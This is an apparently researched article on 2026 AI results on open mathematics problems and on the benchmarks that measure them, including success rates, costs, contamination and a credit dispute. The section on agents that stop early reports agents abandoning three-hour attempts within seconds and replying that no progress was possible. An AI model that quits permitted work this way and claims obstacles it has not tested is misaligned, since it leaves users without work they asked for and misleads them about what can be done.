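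OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is the closest of the 2026 results to discovery on demand. OpenAI named the problem before the attempt, reported the delay and the approximate cost, and used a reliable verifier. The weak point is the success rate, since the September announcement contained a solution to only one of the six open Millennium problems. One in six isn't a fair estimate of the model's ability, though, because the researchers abandoned the other five once Navier–Stokes looked promising. They were looking for any famous problem the model could solve, which is easier than solving one that somebody else has picked.

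The rumours may also have helped. A report that someone has solved a problem is evidence that the problem is within reach, which can justify spending millions of dollars on it. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a bug in a program can now be enough for someone else to find it with AI agents. In this case, the people rumoured to have solved Navier–Stokes had not solved it.

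### The dispute over credit and user data

Those people were Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the Riemann proof two months later. They had proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up when a smooth force acts on the fluid. According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's statement, they had worked on the problem for almost a year, relying heavily on Claude and Codex, and made their breakthrough on 15 August.

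Buckmaster objects to two things. He asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt, and says he got no direct answer for some time. The two sides eventually agreed that OpenAI had sent it within the previous few days, after information about his work had reached the company. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and says he got no answer.

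There was also an argument about authorship. OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write a paper about OpenAI's result. It would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it became public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also says that the two sets of proofs differ significantly, and recognises that the pair were first to solve the forced Euler problem. OpenAI says it contacted them after finishing its own proof, to offer a joint announcement that would recognise their priority, whereas Willison says the pair contacted OpenAI.

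Few dispute the timing, because OpenAI says it started after hearing the rumours. It is still unclear whether the drafts were in the model's training data, which affects how much the model discovered itself. If they were, the model could have learned a method from them, but not the Navier–Stokes proof, which they did not contain. Mathematicians can compare the published proofs to see how much they share, but only OpenAI can examine the training data. Until someone outside the company can do so, a researcher who develops unpublished ideas with a company's chatbot has to take the company's word that those ideas will not help a later model reach the result first.

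### OpenAI's release of 6 October

A month later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company also revealed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so readers can calculate a success rate.

The success rate depends on what counts as success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. At release, 42% had a complete Lean proof.

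| Definition of success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof at release | about 156 | 3.9% |

Later counts change these figures only slightly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) put the number of results at 377 by 19 October, which would make the top row 9.4%. The Lean figure is probably slightly too high, because about 38 of the 290 formalised theorems were not their papers' main theorems. If the same proportion held for the 156 problems, the share with a Lean proof of the right statement would be about 3.4%.

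Some of the papers without Lean proofs were wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Together these are just over 2% of the manuscripts, but readers had only had four days to look for mistakes, so the real share of faulty papers is probably higher.

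The papers also depend on one another. In one, on a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, the model argues that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release and would fail if either were wrong. No one had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of papers from the release in theoretical computer science alone, the field that studies what computers can do and how many steps they need. According to one paper, programs with very little memory gain nothing from making random choices. Another lowers the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices from about n^2.37, the previous best, to roughly n^2.25. OpenAI warns in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", so the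 status of each result depends on whether it has a Lean proof.

Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. Most of the others are general proofs. A model with this much computing power can sometimes find a counterexample by searching until something works.

#### The 45% figure

Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement. At that rate, the model would have produced about 1,800 results from the October list. A success rate depends on the list of problems as much as on the model, and the same 372 results would be 45% of a list of about 830 problems. It also depends on whether partial progress counts. The drop therefore does not show that the model got worse or that the earlier figure was false. Either percentage would be a poor guide to the chance of solving another problem, unless that problem resembled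 the ones on the list.

#### Cost per result

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. OpenAI also said it obtained most of the results by giving a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The Navier–Stokes run used a very different procedure and thousands of times as many tokens.

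These averages exclude failed attempts. The model attempted about 11 problems for each result it produced and 17 for each claimed full solution. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each result costs $1,100 to $11,000 and each full solution $1,700 to $17,000. This is still very cheap for research, but someone with one particular problem would usually pay for an attempt that produced no result.

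On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions "would cost roughly $2,000". Willison (2026) took this as the cost of each solution, though it could also mean the total for all ten. He noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

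OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results in its October release, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the other prompts contained. A prompt that only states the problem is a quite different test from one that also suggests which branch of mathematics to try.

### The quasi-Riemann and Riemann hypotheses

The most important October result concerns the Riemann hypothesis. The relevant zeros of the zeta function all lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, where the real part is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had only excluded zeros from thin regions along the edges of the strip, which get narrower further up. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. By symmetry there are none below 1/8 either,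 so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

Mathematicians call a theorem of this kind a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and it limits how irregular the primes can be. The number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8), whereas the full hypothesis would reduce this to roughly x^(1/2). For primes below 10⁴⁰, the possible error is about 10³⁵ under the theorem and about 10²⁰ under the full hypothesis. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker bound. According to TechSpot, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who proved the theorem would get "an instant Fields Medal".

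The result came with a Lean proof of a nine-line statement based on mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for error in translating the result into Lean. OpenAI noted that the result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean it needed far more than three hours of computing. The average cost of the October results is therefore a poor guide to the cost of this one.

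Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced the proof of the full hypothesis. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions that describe, for example, how primes are divided among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. Alpöge is an expert in the field, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* judged that the result, unlike other recent AI proofs, seemed to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because a specialist collaborated with the AI system, the result is weaker evidence than the October results about what someone without that expertise could get.

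Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code and a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. The Waterloo mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) also confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and he found no errors in his own tests, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

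The proof is hard to understand. An expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Within two days, Rubinstein had used Claude, Codex and Gemini to draft a 265-page guide in the style of an ordinary mathematics paper. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler statements, none of which it fully proves, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

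On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a rewritten proof of the same theorems in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, which makes it more than 200 times shorter than the original, and it passed the same kinds of check. The more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. Much of the original proof's length therefore came from how Claude wrote it, and people may be able to follow the argument itself.

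### Yang–Mills and lattice cryptography

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have calculated with its quantum version for decades, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four-dimensional spacetime. The Millennium problem asks for that proof and for a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, a property called the mass gap. On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of the first part. In November, a committee of five outside experts, including Michael Douglas and Leonard Gross, accepted it but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. The mass gap question was still open in late November.

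Unlike the other cases, Anthropic's cryptography results of 30 November bear directly on the security of a technology. An internal Claude model produced four papers on lattices, with proofs checked in Lean. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given location is extremely hard in that many dimensions, and cryptographers have built codes that rely on this difficulty and that they expect to resist quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of certain lattice systems.

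The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on highly structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. For n = 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial function, n^(log₂ n), is about 10³⁰, while an exponential function such as 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. Lean could certify the theorems, but experts had to work out whether the algorithm put anyone's data at risk. A panel of cryptographers found that it does not break the lattice-based standards that the US government has adopted, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

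### How original the proofs are

The results so far mostly combine existing ideas. The quasi-Riemann proof uses some of Alexander Dunn's techniques, and he called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". According to the paper, its contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. Quanta Magazine quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers as saying that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" in the unit-distance result, though he did not think any human should get credit for the solution.

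This seems to support Wolf and Zahavy, who doubted that language models could supply the new ideas that the deepest problems need, but experts were wrong about whether this problem needed them. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had long expected that proving a quasi-Riemann hypothesis would require new concepts. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined anyone would prove such a strong intermediate result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis itself. Recombining existing ideas went much further than experts had expected, and they may be equally wrong about other problems that seem to require a conceptual leap.

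It is too early to say the same of the full Riemann proof. Only someone who understands the argument well enough to see which parts are new can judge its originality.

### The value of an unread proof

An unread proof is still valuable to mathematicians. The theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold whether or not anyone can follow the proof's 17 million lines, and mathematicians can build on a new theorem before they understand its proof. Four other papers in the October release cite the quasi-Riemann result, and someone posted a follow-up paper within days.

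Many mathematicians still think the race to solve problems is harming the subject. More than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", which warned that the rush threatens the purpose of mathematical research. Readers normally learn from a proof why a theorem is true and pick up methods they can use elsewhere. If an AI system solves a famous problem without giving anyone those methods, mathematicians lose a reason to develop them.

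This objection is strongest when a proof stays unread, but experts have been quick to read the important ones. Radziwiłł, Dunn and other number theorists had begun to understand the quasi-Riemann proof less than two weeks after it appeared. The Riemann proof shrank to less than 1/200 of its original length in five days. An unread proof is probably a real but incomplete gain, which becomes a full one if somebody explains it. Somebody is likely to explain the Riemann proof, since so many people care about the hypothesis. It is much less certain that anyone will explain the several hundred other papers that arrived on 6 October, because expert readers are scarce and AI can now produce proofs faster than experts can read them.

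### Chosen problems and missing failures

In nearly all of these cases, the company that built the model also chose the problems and decided what to publish. Companies have good reason to announce the proof of a famous theorem but little reason to report failed attempts, so someone who reads only the announcements will overestimate how often the models succeed. The research group Epoch AI observes that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which "have not disclosed much about the experiments".

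Selection can also happen within a single problem. First Proof is a set of research problems that mathematicians put together to test AI. OpenAI said that for some of these problems, it submitted the best of a few attempts, as judged by people, and that its staff sometimes suggested the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful earlier. Both are sensible ways to get a proof, but a user who doesn't know which attempt is promising and has no expert to ask should expect to do worse.

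Access to the models is also a problem. When OpenAI published the September and October results, it had not released the model behind them, though it said it was working towards a release. An advisory group of mathematicians it had consulted asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish but rejected this request, arguing that it has to evaluate its internal models to develop better tools for mathematics.

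OpenAI got the 9.3% figure by running its own model on its own list of problems. A mathematician who brings a different problem to a public chatbot could do much worse, or better if her problem is easier than the ones on the list. A test would give a better estimate of her chances if outsiders chose the problems beforehand, ran models that anyone can use, and counted every failure.

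## Tests that separate solving a problem from finding its published answer

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The model had instead found ten solutions that other people had already published. Testing AI on open problems requires knowing which problems are still open, and the episode showed that this can be hard to establish.

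eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. On 12 October, the OpenAI researcher Sebastien Bubeck called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" because it had noticed that someone solved Erdős problem 339 twenty years earlier. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at the company, then reported that the model had done the same for ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, turned this into "10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", in a post he later deleted.

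Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. That is harsh on Bubeck, who had openly described a literature search. The false claim was Weil's description of the problems as "unsolved".

The mistake was easy to make because a problem labelled open may already have a published solution. The mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website listing Erdős's problems in 2023 because, Quanta Magazine reports, he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. At the end of October 2025, the site labelled 685 of its 1,105 problems open. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney explain that the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution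 and failed to find one. GPT-5 found solutions that those searches had missed. It also found partial progress on ten other problems and helped correct a misprint in an eleventh, so the search was useful to mathematicians even though it solved nothing new.

### Google DeepMind's sweep of 700 problems

Two months later, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave all 700 problems then labelled open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia checks its proofs in ordinary language before returning them. People then graded the proofs that passed this check.

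| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Labelled open on Bloom's site | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| At least partly new | 4 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 addressed a version of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Of the other 13, Aletheia had found published solutions to five. It had solved four more by itself, but people later found solutions to those in the literature too. Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A 1981 paper had answered problem 1089 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors noticing.

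That leaves four new results, or 0.6% of the 700, and two of those settled only part of a problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against using 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include retrieved answers as well as proofs and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Even four may be too high, since the count was once nine, then five in the first version of the paper, and fell each time because somebody found an earlier solution. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, from November 2026, still gives four.

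Feng and colleagues report that searching the literature, which Lean cannot help with, took them longer than checking the proofs. They also describe a subtler danger, "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model may reproduce an argument it absorbed in training without any sign that it is doing so. They read Aletheia's reasoning logs for the four rediscoveries and saw no direct copying, but the logs cannot show where an idea came from.

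The team's experts judged that none of the four new results would have made a research paper alone, and they put some at the level of student exercises. The best of them, on problem 1051, did lead to a paper after people and AI generalised it. By May 2026, AI had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a far harder Erdős problem, so the sweep is a poor guide to what later models can do. It still shows how much work it takes to get discoveries from a list of AI answers.

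### How OpenFrontiers controls access to the answer

In *OpenFrontiers* (October 2026), Yao, Wang and Zhang took recently solved problems, whose answers and solution dates were known, and varied whether an AI agent could look up the answers. Their collection contains 110 problems solved in 2026 and 90 that were still open. They tested agents on 50 of these, 40 solved and 10 open, chosen mainly for importance and for the reliability of the Lean statements. The 40 include the unit-distance conjecture and Navier–Stokes.

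Each agent received one problem at a time as a Lean statement, in an isolated computing environment with Lean and Python. It had three hours and one attempt. Only a Lean proof that two independent checkers accepted would count, so an agent got no credit for a convincing argument in English or for guessing the right answer to a yes-or-no question. The researchers repeated the test under three conditions:

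- **Closed-book:** the agent could not search for anything.
- **Frozen retrieval:** it could search preprints, Wikipedia and similar sites, but only as they stood before 6 January 2026, when none of the solutions had appeared.
- **Live web:** it could search the internet as it was, published solutions included.

They also ran everything twice. In one version, the session ended when the agent stopped working. In the other, the software reopened the session, told the agent how much time remained and suggested things to try.

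| Agent | Median minutes before stopping, if left alone | Closed-book, left alone | Closed-book, told to continue | Live web, told to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.1 | 2 | 7 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.7 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90.0 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.2 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 180 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

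The last three columns give problems solved out of 40. The agents solved between 0 and 7 closed-book, and the best one solved 27 with the live web. Across both versions of the test, the seven agents produced 181 live-web solutions, and in 167 of those cases the agent had first fetched a published solution. Background literature from frozen retrieval made no consistent difference, so the live web helped by giving agents access to the answer itself.

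The closed-book scores also rest on very few problems. Without the live web, the agents produced 53 solutions to only eight problems, and 44 of those solutions were to three problems that people had originally solved with short constructions. Of the 21 problems that the researchers rated most important, the agents solved only Stallings' equaliser conjecture in group theory, and only once. A single explicit example settles that conjecture, so a program can search for one.

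Even with retrieval, the best agent failed on 13 problems whose solutions were online, although 34 of the 40 had a public Lean proof. In three live-web runs, the checkers accepted a proof of a problem from the "open" group. Yao and colleagues report that no agent solved an open problem without fetching a published solution, which suggests that the "open" label was out of date, as it had been in October 2025.

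#### Removing contaminated problems

A closed-book agent can still have seen the answer in training. The usual precaution is to test a model only on problems whose solutions appeared after its knowledge cutoff. Yao and colleagues thought this was too weak, because an AI system had supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 solved problems. A company's newer model may have learned from the older one that found the proof, even if the proof was published after the newer model's cutoff.

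They therefore calculated a second score for each model, leaving out every problem whose solution appeared on or before the model's cutoff and every problem that a model from the same company had solved. This left 30 of the 40 problems for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 15 for the OpenAI models and only 5 for DeepSeek's, which came out in September. GPT-6.1 Sol had solved seven problems, and four of them were among its remaining 15.

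Four out of 15 is a higher percentage than seven out of 40 because the rule removes many of the hardest problems, which OpenAI's own models had solved, and keeps the three with short constructions. The result on the 15 problems is better evidence that the model worked something out, but it is a less reliable guide to how often the model would do so on important problems.

#### Erdős problem 152

A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. In {1, 2, 5, 7}, for example, the sums are 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14. Two of these, 12 and 14, are isolated, meaning that no other sum differs from either by 1. Problem 152 concerns how many isolated sums a large Sidon set must have.

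Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that searches for Lean proofs, solved it, and the proof has been public since 3 April 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that DeepMind ran the system on all 353 Erdős statements then available in one Lean collection, and that it unambiguously resolved four, including this one.

In OpenFrontiers, the agents failed all 28 attempts at problem 152 without the live web. With the live web, they solved it in 11 of 14 attempts. In each of the 11, the agent had opened the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to DeepMind's proof. Someone who saw only the finished Lean files could reasonably have concluded that most current agents can solve this problem.

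The proof was public in April, before the cutoff the researchers assigned to each of the seven models, so the stricter score excludes this problem for all of them. Yet no agent could reproduce the proof closed-book. A published solution may be missing from a model's training data, or the model may not have learned it well enough to write it out in Lean. The exclusion rule therefore probably discards some problems that were a fair test.

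### Agents that stop early

Left alone, the Claude and GPT agents used very little of their three hours. Half of Claude Sonnet 5.5's closed-book attempts ended within about 20 seconds, and only 3 of its 50 attempts left a Lean file to grade. GPT-6 Luna left none. Their scores of zero mostly reflect that they did not try, so they are weak evidence of what the agents could have done.

When the software told them to continue, GPT-6.1 Sol went from two solutions to seven, Claude Sonnet 5.5 from none to four, and GPT-6 Luna from none to two. On the problems left after applying the contamination rule, the gains were smaller: from two to four out of 15 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from none to three out of 30 for Claude. Some of this could be luck, since each model had one attempt per problem, and GLM-5.3 fell from two solutions to none. Most of Claude's continued attempts stalled because it kept replying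 that no progress was possible, while Qwen3.8-27B usually worked until the limit and still solved nothing.

Someone who types an open question into a chatbot once is in roughly the position of the researcher who left the agents alone. If the chatbot quickly answers that the problem is beyond current methods, the user learns little, because the model may have spent only seconds on it. Asking it to keep working takes little effort and sometimes helps, as Jarred Sumner found with the zeros of the zeta function. But even after hours of such requests, the best result was seven out of 40, on problems that somebody had already shown to be solvable.

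If a chatbot with web access returns a correct solution, somebody has probably published it. The user can check by asking for the source and searching for one independently. If the question is open, there is no published solution to find, so the closed-book scores are the relevant ones. Most users also have no checker, and a chatbot's wrong proof can look as good as a right one. People marked 137 of Aletheia's 200 gradable answers as fundamentally flawed, even though those answers had passed Aletheia's own check.

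### Obscure conjectures and famous ones

Three Epoch AI projects test models on open problems. This makes retrieving a published answer much less of a worry, but there has to be a way to tell whether a new answer is right. Two of the projects require a proof in Lean, and the third uses problems whose answer is a specific object that a program can check.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested AI models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database to which anyone can propose entries. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 147 of them, or 30%. GPT-5.5 reached 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random sample of 100 conjectures, with the limit raised to $200, Claude Fable 5 reached 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%. AlphaProof Nexus, which used a much more elaborate search procedure but an older model, had resolved 9% of the full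 set.

Opus spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it resolved, not counting failed attempts. If every failed attempt used its full $50, the cost per result rises to about $127, which is still very little for a theorem. Spending more helped, but with diminishing returns, as each tenfold increase added about ten percentage points. Neither a library of 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more complex agent made a difference.

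Most of these conjectures are obscure. The people who assembled the set had Gemini pick ones that were "not famous open problems", and for 47% of them, the sequence's database entry lists no links or references. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. The scores therefore measure how often AI can settle a question that few people, perhaps nobody, had seriously tried to answer. A few of the Lean statements may also make the conjecture easier by misstating it.

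FrontierMath Erdős, by contrast, tests models on 68 conjectures that were all open in August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models made one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom designed the test partly in response to a lecture in which Terence Tao listed what was missing from the evidence on AI and open problems, including failed attempts, costs, the extent of human help and the overlap with earlier literature.

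A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A model can thus solve nearly every problem on an exam written by experts and still fail on nearly all the important questions that experts cannot answer.

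Epoch AI also let Astra try again with larger budgets, and Astra eventually solved five of the 68 problems, for more than $220,000 in total. One of the extra three was Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total, such as the powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by constructing, for any chosen fraction and suitable large n, a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

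The third project, FrontierMath: Open Problems, had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. Mathematicians proposed them, and an editorial board sorted them into four levels of importance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". For each problem, Epoch AI wrote a program that checks a proposed answer. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI runs new models four times on each problem but does not publish percentage scores, because it retires a problem once an AI system solves it. Its rough guess is that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the kind the program could check, so even a perfect system would fall short of 100%.

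Epoch AI's individual decisions about whom to credit are more informative than a score would be. In August, it provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with 1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians had been looking for one since 2005, when they found the previous missing case, order 428. A day earlier, Epoch AI had credited people with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, because one of the solvers said the boundary between the human and AI reasoning was unclear. According to the change log of its *FrontierMath* page, such cases became common enough that in September it added the label "human + AI".

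Importance was also hard to judge in advance. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the first problem on the list that AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it. In July, Epoch AI removed the problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. That judgment may well be correct, but if people tend to re-examine a problem's importance only after AI has solved it, the record will understate what AI has done.

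### Why the laboratories' results look so much better

Astra scored 3% on Bloom's list in a year when AI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. Much of the apparent contrast comes from comparing a rate with a count. OpenAI's internal model produced its 372 results in October from about 4,000 attempts, and only about 3.9% of the attempts had led to a full solution with a complete Lean proof by the time of release. That rate is close to Astra's, for a similar amount of computing per problem.

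The match is partly a coincidence, since the models and problems were different, and two successes in 68 attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 0.4% and 10%. But it leaves less to explain than the headlines suggest, because a company that solves one problem in 25 and tries thousands could have hundreds of theorems to announce.

Success rates on open problems depend heavily on which problems are chosen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44% and 43% of the sampled OEIS conjectures with a $200 limit, but neither solved any of Bloom's 68 problems with a $300 limit. Both tests required Lean proofs and used similar agents, and little besides the problems differed. A success rate therefore means very little without a description of the problems.

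Model strength also fairly clearly matters, at least on two problems. Astra solved Erdős problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300. The other four models failed in all eight of their attempts at these problems. OpenFrontiers did not include Astra or any Claude Fable model, so its scores were probably low partly because it tested weaker systems.

Time is another likely reason. Each of Astra's solutions on Bloom's list took at least five hours, and the disproof of problem 1 took 27 hours in one attempt and 84 in another. OpenFrontiers allowed three hours. It gave a single agent that long to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI had solved with about 10,000 agents working in parallel at the end of an 88-hour effort. Nobody has run Astra with the three-hour limit or the OpenFrontiers models with a longer one, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due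 to time and how much to the model.

Repeated attempts help on some problems and not on others. Astra solved two of Bloom's problems every time and another three only some of the time. It made a total of 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining 63 and solved none of them. An average success rate is most misleading when results are split like this. Retrying makes sense for a problem that Astra solves only some of the time, but for most of the list, a few more attempts at this price would probably have been wasted.

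Extra computing can also be used to run a model within a larger, better organised system. First Proof (2026) tested AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published, and experts graded the written proofs. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36, while ProofCouncil, an academic team's system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Since the model and problems were the same, the difference came from the system around the model and its higher spending, though with only ten problems, luck could explain some of it. The test cannot separate the effect of the system's design from that of the extra spending.

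The demand for a formal proof is the hardest factor to isolate. An agent may find a correct argument and then run out of budget while translating it, especially if the argument uses a theorem that mathlib lacks. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines derive a deep result that the English version could cite.

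The gap between Astra's seven out of ten at First Proof, where it could write in English, and its 3% on Bloom's list is a poor measure of this effect. The First Proof problems all had solutions of at most 12 pages, whereas no one who tried Bloom's problems had solved them. OpenAI's October release offers a better clue. About a third of the claimed full solutions had no complete Lean proof at release, so a Lean-only rule would have excluded them. The rule's true effect could be larger or smaller, because OpenAI did not have to work within a fixed budget for the Lean proofs, and some of the claimed solutions without one may be wrong. To measure it properly, experts would have to grade the written arguments behind failed Lean attempts in a test such as FrontierMath Erdős.

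Outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the laboratories' success comes from models that are better than the public ones. Epoch AI calls results such as the unit-distance disproof "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, but these results don't show how often the unreleased models can do so.

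## Experiments on open-ended research and scientific judgement

No program can check whether a question was worth asking or an experiment worth running, the way Lean can check a proof. Researchers who test AI on this kind of work need a substitute, usually a score that the system must improve or an expert with time to read its results. In tests that several groups ran in 2026, AI agents were excellent at calculations that experts had set up for them, but poor at research in which they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

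### Physics problems with a numerical answer

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for problems from current research whose answers nobody could guess or look up. They collected 50, on topics from fluid flow to black holes. A leading specialist could solve a typical one without AI in about a day or less.

Many contributors took a calculation from one of their own papers and changed its conditions. For example, one paper's black hole calculation used a five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem required the four-dimensional version. A solver had to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them, which took one of the paper's authors about a day.

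Five agents tried every problem once with web search and once without it. The costs below are for the runs with web search on all 50 problems, at list prices.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved closed-book | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 |

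Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. Chandra and colleagues had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the contributors, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. The small difference between the two conditions suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature, since many problems need detailed formulas from earlier papers.

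No agent solved the remaining problem, in which they were given a curve and had to find an equation that would generate it. This task is closer to a theorist's work than the other 49 because it requires working backwards from data to a law. However, the solution depends on a slightly loose reading of the question, so we can't conclude much from this failure.

Each agent had only one run per condition, and a few answers may have leaked because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. The grading also covered only the final number. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing and extending results in theoretical physics, starts from the premise that numerical agreement does not prove that an analytical argument is valid. The failures it found included missing arguments as well as bad algebra.

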